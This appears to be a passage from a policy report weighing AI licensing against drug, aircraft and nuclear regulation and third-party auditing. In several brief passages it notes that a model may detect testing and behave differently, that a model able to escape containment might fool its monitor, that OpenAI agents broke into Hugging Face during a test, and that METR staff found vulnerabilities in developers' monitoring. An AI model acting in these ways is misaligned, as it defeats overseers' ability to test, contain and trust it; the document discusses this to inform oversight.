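Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, blamed the 1962 law for the whole decline. His statistical model of the market before 1962 predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards if the law had stayed the same. He also found that the United States got slightly more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many as Britain between 1966 and 1971.

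Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money the law had saved them on useless ones. By his estimate, the law caused a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have screened out bad ones about as well as the FDA did. A 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers and their advisers gave to attempts to judge whether the rules were too strict.

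There are good reasons to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. It doesn't count anyone whom the law saved from a dangerous drug. The number of new drugs had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that earlier fall to market conditions, but he fitted his model to only 15 years of data. Other economists proposed different causes for the decline after the law passed, such as a shortage of promising research leads.

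His evidence on drug quality supports the law more than his conclusion does. In the American Medical Association's evaluations, he counted drugs that might not work or that had a cheaper alternative, and found 16 among 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 and nine among 94 from 1964 to 1970. The improvement was borderline statistically significant.

The 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs, but by an uncertain amount. Its effect is also an imperfect guide to AI licensing, because Peltzman measured what happened when Congress added proof of effectiveness and tighter control of trials to an existing safety rule. An AI license that required only proof of safety would be closer to the 1938 law, under which companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year. It could still be as burdensome as the 1962 law if proving a model safe took as much testing as proving a drug works.

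### How strict the standard should be

A useless drug will sometimes pass a trial by luck. The conventional standard lets this happen 2.5% of the time, so if companies tested 1,000 useless drugs, about 25 would pass. A stricter standard would let fewer through but would also reject more drugs that work.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, looked for the approval threshold that would do patients the least overall harm, counting both the approval of useless drugs and the rejection of effective ones. In the working-paper version, they calculated it for 25 of the deadliest diseases. For pancreatic cancer, the best threshold would let through 27.9% of useless drugs. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it would let through 1.2%. By this measure, the FDA is much too cautious about some diseases and slightly too lax about others.

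The reasoning is the same as in the release rule for AI models, which weighs the losses from delay against the potential harm. But Isakov and colleagues could base their estimates on a 2010 study of how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes.

Their result is still evidence against using a single pass mark for every model. A model that only vetted hospital security teams can use might reasonably face an easier test than one whose weights anyone can download. However, a patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk in the hope of a benefit, while an early AI release may hurt people who don't gain from it.

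### Whether a frontier model is enough like a drug

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on the FDA, and Carson Ezell use "approval regulation" to mean rules under which a company must run certain experiments before the government decides whether to license its product. They think copying this system directly would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed 20 experts, is more hopeful and wants general-purpose models to require regulators' approval before they go on sale.

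A drug stays the same molecule after approval, while AI developers keep changing their models and giving them new tools. The FDA has some experience with this problem because it also regulates medical software. A company can submit a plan for future changes with its application, then make those changes without a new approval, though a new use needs one. This partly answers Ball's worry that licensing couldn't cope with frequent updates. The FDA also has a faster route for devices that resemble an approved one, but the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that this route has a problem called predicate creep. Each new device is similar to the last, but after several generations the newest may have drifted far from the original use. If an AI office approved each update because it was small, the model could end up very different from the one the office had tested.

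The FDA also judges a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, but a general-purpose model has no such use. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* questions what it would mean to prove such a model safe. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* concludes that drug-style approval works best for a specific application and might be unworkable for the underlying model. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to check both, because a model's dangerous ability may spread to thousands of applications before anyone examines them.

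AI Now is right about a tool that recommends cancer treatments, since a regulator can compare its advice with a doctor's. But some dangers don't depend on the intended use. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability whether a company sells it as a tutor or a legal assistant. A regulator could therefore test the underlying model for a short list of these dangers and leave everything else to the agencies that oversee particular uses.

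Drug regulators can usually measure the harm they are looking for. They know roughly how many people of a given age have heart attacks, so they can tell if a drug causes more. Wrong medical advice from a chatbot can be counted in a similar way, but there is no known baseline rate of AI-assisted pandemics to compare with.

Controlled trials are possible in AI and in some ways easier than for drugs. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and compare them with a group that has none. They can also run identical copies of a model on thousands of tasks in a day. But they have to use a harmless substitute for the catastrophe, and a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

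Drugs and AI models differ most in whom they can harm. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, so a phase 1 trial with 80 volunteers endangers about 80 people. There are exceptions, such as thalidomide, whose worst victims were the patients' children. But one person with a capable hacking model can attack thousands of strangers, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when the model had no customers. Starting with a few users therefore limits accidents and everyday misuse much better than it limits attacks like these.

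AI regulators may have an advantage on the last point, the ability to run the experiment themselves. The FDA doesn't run most drug trials. It approves the design, the company pays for the trial, and FDA reviewers check the results. Repeating a trial with 3,000 patients would take years. CAISI can rerun a developer's tests in days if it has the model and enough computing power. It would need many more people to do this for every frontier model under a licensing law, though probably far fewer than the FDA's 18,000 employees, who also oversee food, medical devices and tobacco.

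### What an AI regulator could borrow

The FDA's right to see a company's evidence would transfer well to AI. A drug company must send the FDA its plan before starting a trial in people, so it can't easily run two trials and report only the better one. Under such a rule, the auditor in the earlier biological weapons example would have known about the missing trial from the start. The FDA also agrees with the company beforehand on which results will count as success, which makes it harder to weaken that standard later. In some cases, the FDA can also read the company's internal emails.

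All this works because the company can't sell the drug until the FDA is satisfied. A former chief counsel of the agency told the Ada Lovelace Institute that companies therefore have an interest in educating the FDA about new technology. If a regulator instead had to prove a model dangerous, it would have to get the same information from a developer that gained by withholding it. Large drug trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, which keeps small companies out, but frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions or more a year on AI.

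The final decision in drug approval is harder to copy. The FDA approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. An AI office could honestly conclude only that a model had passed tests for certain dangers with particular safeguards in place.

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests starting with fairly light approval requirements and strong disclosure rules, then tightening the requirements as the regulator learns. The FDA developed in much this way. A 1906 law banned mislabeled and adulterated drugs, and Congress added requirements for proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, but only after people had died in each case. Learning from mistakes is a much worse plan if the first serious mistake could be a pandemic, and the institute itself wants AI regulators to act before a disaster.

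### Approvals just before the deadline

By the 1990s, the main complaint about the FDA was that it approved drugs too slowly. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. These became six months for priority drugs and, after 1997, ten months for most others. The FDA had to meet them for nine in ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

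Approvals soon bunched up just before the deadline. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) looked at priority drugs still under review at the start of each month. The FDA was about eight times as likely to approve one in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

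Carpenter had already linked the rush to safety problems in a 2008 study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. The FDA found errors in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Between 1993 and 2005, the FDA approved 88 drugs close to a deadline. Of these, 15% later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious warning on a drug label, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a few from one group to the other would change the result a lot.

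The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and took account of the disease each one treated and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were about three times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were about seven times as high, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 32. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers rushed the last part of the review, when they settle the warnings on the label and consult outside experts. FDA staff complained of such rushing in a 2003 government survey.

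The pattern could also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and may cause more problems later. To check, the team compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that had taken a similar time to approve before deadlines existed, and the near-deadline drugs still had more problems. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, object that the study contains clear data errors and ignores obvious alternative causes. With corrected data and more controls, they found no statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the reanalysis wrong. It is well established that approvals bunch near deadlines, but researchers still disagree about whether this causes harm.

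An AI licensing office would face the same temptation to rush, because a missed deadline is obvious immediately, while a bad approval may take years to discover. Congress could reduce the pressure by keeping the office's budget independent of its speed and letting reviewers extend a deadline when a late test reveals something new. The conditions on a license, such as who may use a model's hacking abilities, are most like a drug label. Reviewers would probably settle them last, so rushing would affect them most.

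These studies provide much less evidence about the 30-day access window in the June 2026 executive order. Carpenter's team compared drugs approved at different times under the same deadline, so the results don't show that short deadlines are worse than long ones. The order's window also doesn't end with an approval decision, so officials have none to rush. The FDA's six- or ten-month reviews follow years of trials, while officials testing a new model may have little evidence except the developer's own results.

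A closer comparison is the 30 days the FDA gets before a drug's first trial in people, since both periods come before anyone outside the developer uses the product. But the FDA can stop that trial, in which fewer than 100 people usually take the drug. Under the order, officials can't stop the developer, and the first outside users may be companies the size of Apple and Microsoft.

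## What aircraft certification and nuclear licensing show

A reactor accident can force whole towns to evacuate, and a software flaw in one airliner is usually in every other plane of that model. In these ways, reactors and airliners resemble frontier AI more than drugs do. The US government has required licenses for reactors and certification for airliners for decades.

### Approving the design, the factory and each plane

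A manufacturer needs three approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a new jet. A type certificate approves the design. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a production certificate lets the company build planes to that design. Each plane also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The airline needs its own certificate, which covers areas including maintenance and pilot training.

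A type certificate is much like a license to release a model. The airline's certificate is closer to trusted access, because it depends on who will operate the aircraft and how. A production certificate would have little use in AI, since every copy of a model file is identical.

To get a design approved, the manufacturer has to meet numerical targets. The worse a failure would be, the rarer it must be.

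| Severity | Example | Target, per hour of flight |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The crew has much more work to do | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people on board die or suffer serious injuries | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The plane crashes | Less than 1 in 1 billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can show by test flights alone that a plane meets the last target. Engineers instead calculate whether it does from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

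This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because two computers running the same code have the same bugs. Aviation regulators therefore require the company to write and check its code by strict methods, such as tracing each part of the program to a written requirement, rather than asking for a failure rate. An AI developer can't apply these methods to a model's weights, since nobody wrote them line by line.

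### Investigating crashes

After a plane crash in the US, the National Transportation Safety Board works out the cause. It can't write rules or fine anyone. Because it is independent of the FAA, it can criticize the FAA's decisions as freely as the airline's. The law keeps its final reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies and crews less reason to hide what they know.

Flying has become much safer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an FAA estimate that US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell 95% in the two decades to 2018. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. MIT's Arnold Barnett estimates that, worldwide, about one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in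 2018–2022.

Certification probably explains only part of the improvement. The US government has certified aircraft designs since 1927, so having a certification system can't by itself explain an improvement that began 70 years later. Stricter standards for new planes helped, but so did better training, cockpit warnings about terrain and nearby aircraft, and programs in which airlines share data about close calls. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects. Design approval also can't prevent some kinds of accidents. In January 2025, 67 people died when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, although neither aircraft had broken down.

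### How the 737 MAX got approved

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus jet. Boeing put larger engines on a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and their size and position made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, the company added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it authorize a manufacturer's own employees to check designs on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA was supposed to review new and safety-critical features itself, so whether it reviewed MCAS depended heavily on how Boeing described the system.

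| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates wrongly in a simulator, and finds the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training |
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who acts for the FAA asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS |
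| March 2016 | Boeing makes MCAS more powerful at low speeds; hours later, it gets the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| March 2017 | The FAA approves the plane |
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
| March 10, 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
| March 13, 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX, after China, the EU and Canada have acted |

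MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing used a single sensor because its safety analysis hadn't rated the risk as catastrophic. Boeing expected pilots to step in if MCAS malfunctioned, but most of them didn't know MCAS existed.

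Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a problem within four seconds. Four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived "undue pressure".

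AIN reports that the FAA's flight test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers had concentrated on features that looked riskier, such as the engines and landing gear. Boeing sent its formal risk assessments for MCAS more than four years into a five-year review. FAA managers said this timing wasn't unusual.

Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, but its accusation of concealment has other support. Boeing admitted to conspiring to defraud the United States, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the conspiracy charge if Boeing paid and invested more than $1.1 billion (Fortune, 2025).

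### A warning the day before, and another after the first crash

The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS pushed down the nose of the same plane. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it, and they landed safely. The captain logged some of the warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew never learned about the fix.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't changed. It warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Even with excellent incident reports, an AI regulator could similarly leave a dangerous model in use while its developer works on a fix, so it needs to decide beforehand what kind of incident will make it suspend a model.

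### The 2020 reform and the cost of stricter checks

Boeing redesigned MCAS to be weaker and to read both sensors. The FAA checked the changes itself instead of delegating the work, according to HSToday, and approved the plane's return in November 2020. But Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during that review.

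Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the next month. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can take over a critical function without a command from the crew, and how that system might fail. The FAA has to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who pressure them face penalties. Before the FAA delegates a check on a critical feature, it must also examine the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

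The stricter process has been slow. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026). The agency did or directly reviewed the work on flight controls and other critical areas. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) attributes much of the delay to the new law. Boeing had expected to deliver the first MAX 10 in 2023. The FAA approved that plane only in October 2026, when customers were still waiting for 1,555 of them, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Technical problems also contributed to the MAX 10's delay.

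The FAA has since run a useful test of delegation. It had taken away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 jets, but from September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these planes in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA had found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own, and in July 2026 it gave Boeing back full authority to issue the certificates, as Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports.

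An AI regulator could copy the FAA's comparison by repeating a random share of a developer's safety tests and checking whether the results match. But Boeing knew the FAA was making the comparison. An airworthiness check also tests only whether a plane matches its approved design, and the planes that crashed had MCAS just as Boeing had designed it. The comparison is therefore much better evidence for letting a company check copies of an approved design than for letting it judge its own new design.

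### Permission to build a reactor and permission to run it

Every US commercial reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the older process, in which a company first applies for a construction permit by submitting the design, site data and an analysis of possible accidents. NRC staff and an independent committee of experts review the plan, and a three-member board holds a public hearing. Once the design is final, the company applies for an operating license.

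The company may spend billions on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. In 1989 the NRC added a combined license that covers both construction and operation. The license lists the tests that the finished plant must pass, and the company can't start operating it until the NRC has verified the results. Opponents can get a hearing at that point only if they show that the plant has failed or will fail to meet the license's criteria. A company can also use a reactor design that the NRC has already certified, which stops anyone from reopening questions settled during certification.

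Under a combined license for AI, a developer would know before training which tests the finished model had to pass. That would address the complaint that developers can't predict what the government will object to. But while a reactor's designers know what they are building, a new model may have an ability that nobody thought to test for.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, usually at least two at each. They can go where they like, watch work in progress and talk to staff. The NRC moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

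The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies in much the same way. Inspectors don't need a complete theory of how models work to see whether staff switched off a monitor, ran a model outside its sandbox or ignored an alarm. Resident inspectors could also have helped with a problem like MCAS, because they can hear about a worrying test without waiting for the company to report it. They would still have to recognize the test's importance, which the FAA's flight test staff apparently did not.

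### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

In the 1970s, a team led by MIT's Norman Rasmussen developed probabilistic risk assessment for reactors. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years. Now suppose that one in ten generator failures has a cause that disables both. The plant then loses all power about once in 10,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded nearly all the emergency generators at the reactors that melted down.

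The same error can occur in an AI safety case, for instance if a model that can escape containment can also fool the monitor. Drawing the paths helps reviewers find shared causes even when nobody knows the exact probabilities. But it doesn't give an AI regulator a reliable total, because no one has decades of AI failure rates to put into the calculation.

Even nuclear estimates of total risk are rough. The NRC aims for less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those reactors had very different designs and regulators, so this isn't a fair test of the American target, but it is a reason to be wary of calculations that show a small risk.

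### Whether licensing made reactors expensive

NuScale, an American company, applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016. It says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. The NRC finished its technical review in 2020 and certified the design in January 2023, six years after the application. A leading AI developer could afford the money, but six years would be too long to wait because language models improve so quickly. Six years before December 2026, GPT-3 was one of the most capable.

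Critics of the NRC blame regulation for the high cost of nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, new rules forced companies to redo work on half-built plants while they paid interest on their loans. But the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had most of their troubles after they got their combined licenses in 2012, following about four years of review. The project's cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion, and the reactors opened roughly seven years late. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* quotes a speaker named Bell as saying that the biggest challenges of the first combined-license projects had "little or nothing to do" with the licensing process. Bell stressed finishing the design before construction and supervising suppliers.

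Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in US nuclear plant costs from 1976 to 1987. Some of the extra supervision was probably there to satisfy regulators. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet its construction costs fell over several decades while it repeatedly built similar plants, so licensing alone can't explain the American increase. Rule changes during construction are a more convincing explanation, and an AI regulator could avoid them by settling most of its tests before a training run begins.

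Congress and the president have tried to speed up NRC licensing. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for advanced reactors and told the agency to decide within 25 months on some applications that use an approved design at an existing nuclear site. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The NRC finished its safety review of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor that December, about 18 months after accepting the application. It is too early to know whether faster reviews miss more problems, but the FDA's experience with deadlines is a reason to check.

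### Nuclear companies inspect each other

Nine months after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps each plant's score confidential, but other chief executives hear it and the industry's insurer uses it in setting premiums.

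Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO repeatedly criticized the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and top executives left. INPO's advice had much more effect once the NRC had shown that it could shut a plant down.

The companies also had unusual reasons to cooperate. Most sold power in their own territories, so they lost little by helping each other, and they believed another meltdown anywhere could put them all out of business. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their methods secret from each other. A disaster at one might bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller failure could send customers to a rival. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own inspectors, protection from antitrust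 suits and the backing of a regulator. The September 2026 accord with the White House has no such regulator.

### How closely frontier AI resembles either industry

| | Airliners | Reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known science | Engineers can calculate the forces on a wing | Engineers can calculate heat and radiation | No theory reliably predicts what a new model can do |
| Design change | Slow; the MAX is a version of a 1967 plane | Very slow; a combined license lasts 40 years | New models every few months, with updates in between |
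| Failure data | Millions of flights a year, with recorders | Decades of data on parts, few severe accidents | Many small incidents, no catastrophe to learn from |
| Reach of an accident | Usually the people on board and nearby | Sometimes a whole region | Potentially many countries at once |

The contrast between aviation and AI is weaker for aircraft software. Boeing couldn't use the physics of flight to predict how a confused pilot would respond to MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, and half a century of experience with the 737 may have made the FAA less curious about what was new. An AI office could likewise overlook what is new in a model that resembles earlier ones. This happens with medical devices through "predicate creep", in which regulators clear each device because it is similar to an earlier one and small differences add up.

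Incident investigation carries over best to AI. Someone investigating an AI incident would only need to find out what happened, not predict a model's behavior. Unlike an air crash investigator, they could also run the same model in a copy of the same situation thousands of times, if the developer had kept the logs and the exact weights. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack was a start, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A public board could have the legal right to the evidence and could publish its findings for every developer.

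Staged permits could also work for AGI, with some changes. Operators test a new reactor at low power before the NRC lets them run it at full power, much as in a staged release. The NRC can wait for results because an unfueled reactor can't melt down. A model may be able to do harm while it is still in training, so its first permit would have to cover containment as well as the plan for building the model.

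Aviation's numerical safety targets are the hardest tool to apply to AI. They depend on parts with known failure rates and on designs that stay the same long enough for the figures to stay accurate. A regulator that demanded a one-in-a-billion failure rate for a frontier model could not check whether the developer had met it. It could instead set targets for things it can measure, such as how quickly staff can shut a model down or what share of planted attacks a monitor catches, and repeat the measurements on each new model.

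## Whether auditors and regulators can be independent and competent

Someone has to measure how quickly a developer can shut a model down, or what share of planted attacks its monitor catches. Many of the people best able to do this work for the developer or a rival. Those who work elsewhere often need the developer's money, or its permission to see the model. This creates four separate problems:

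- A conflict of interest gives auditors a reason to please the developer, for example because it pays their fee or they own its shares.
- Dependence on access lets the developer stop the work by withholding a model or documents, even if it pays nothing.
- Auditors who lack skill can miss a problem they honestly wanted to find.
- Regulatory capture happens when a public agency comes to serve the industry it regulates.

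Choosing auditors for their competence can make them less independent, and vice versa. A former OpenAI engineer would bring skill to an audit of OpenAI but may still own its shares, while an accountant without shares may not know what to ask.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors' incentives change what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant picks and pays its own certified audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send their results to the plant and the state's pollution board.

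The system had strict rules on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the pollution board over two years. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules:

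- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges remeasured pollution at some of these plants too. For particulates, an important air pollutant, the auditors had reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were.

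Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings at these plants falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest firms.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, mainly by releasing less into water. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest AI audits may likewise change little unless someone acts on a bad report.

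Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered. The trial was also short, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The results may not fully apply to AI, where two competent evaluators can disagree about what a test result means.

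### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised themselves, partly by reviewing each other's work. Arthur Andersen, one of the biggest, audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts in outside partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was auditing work it had helped design.

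Some professions treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That rule would not have flagged Andersen's dependence on Enron, which provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. But Enron mattered far more to the partners and the Houston office that served it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also requires that a committee of independent directors hire the auditor and that the partner in charge of the audit change every five years. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its accounts, and employees who report fraud have legal protection against retaliation.

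The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Fees from public companies and brokers pay for it. But each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

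### What inspections of auditors still find

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) cautions that this lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower.

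| Year of inspection | Deficient audits at the four biggest firms |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The figures up to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 figure, along with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

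The drop to 8% is hard to interpret. At Ernst & Young, deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The industry's Center for Audit Quality, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), sees "meaningful progress".

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the PCAOB has become lax. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB dated the four firms' reports over nine weeks, though a year earlier it had dated them all the same day, which could mean that it removed findings some firms had disputed. The post describes this as speculation. The high deficiency rates at BDO and Grant Thornton are evidence against general laxity, but the post mainly questions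 the inspections of the largest firms.

Inspectors may report fewer findings because audits have improved or because inspections have softened. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI could create the same ambiguity. It would help if this overseer had to publish any finding it removed between its draft and final reports, and explain why. In financial auditing, the law keeps those drafts secret.

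### The auditors that six AI companies must hire

The six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 can each choose and pay their own, unless the government adds rules. An auditor that worked only for these six and earned the same from each would get 17% of its revenue from every client, which is over the usual limit for a single client. If several specialist auditors shared the work, each would depend even more on its clients. A big accounting firm would stay well under the limit, but Arthur Andersen was also well under it when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

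Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly holds a developer's shares from leading an audit of it. They would still let shareholders help if they disclosed their holdings, and let recent employees do narrow technical tasks. This seems a sensible compromise while experts are scarce, though a lead auditor could sign off on work done by a specialist with a conflict of interest.

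### How METR and Apollo get money and access

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to limited donations from individual employees of AI companies, but it now refuses money from employees of frontier developers.

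METR still depends on developers for free use of their models and for confidential information. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR the full draft of a report on sabotage risk and a redacted version, and supplied more evidence on request, according to METR (2025). When METR reviewed a later Anthropic report, it read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

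This access can produce unwelcome findings, as METR's list of updates shows. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Another three-week test, with an employee of Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI. METR published accounts of both, so evaluators don't always keep quiet about a developer they depend on. But both companies had given METR access, and a developer with more to hide could refuse. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR acknowledged the limits of its role and explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

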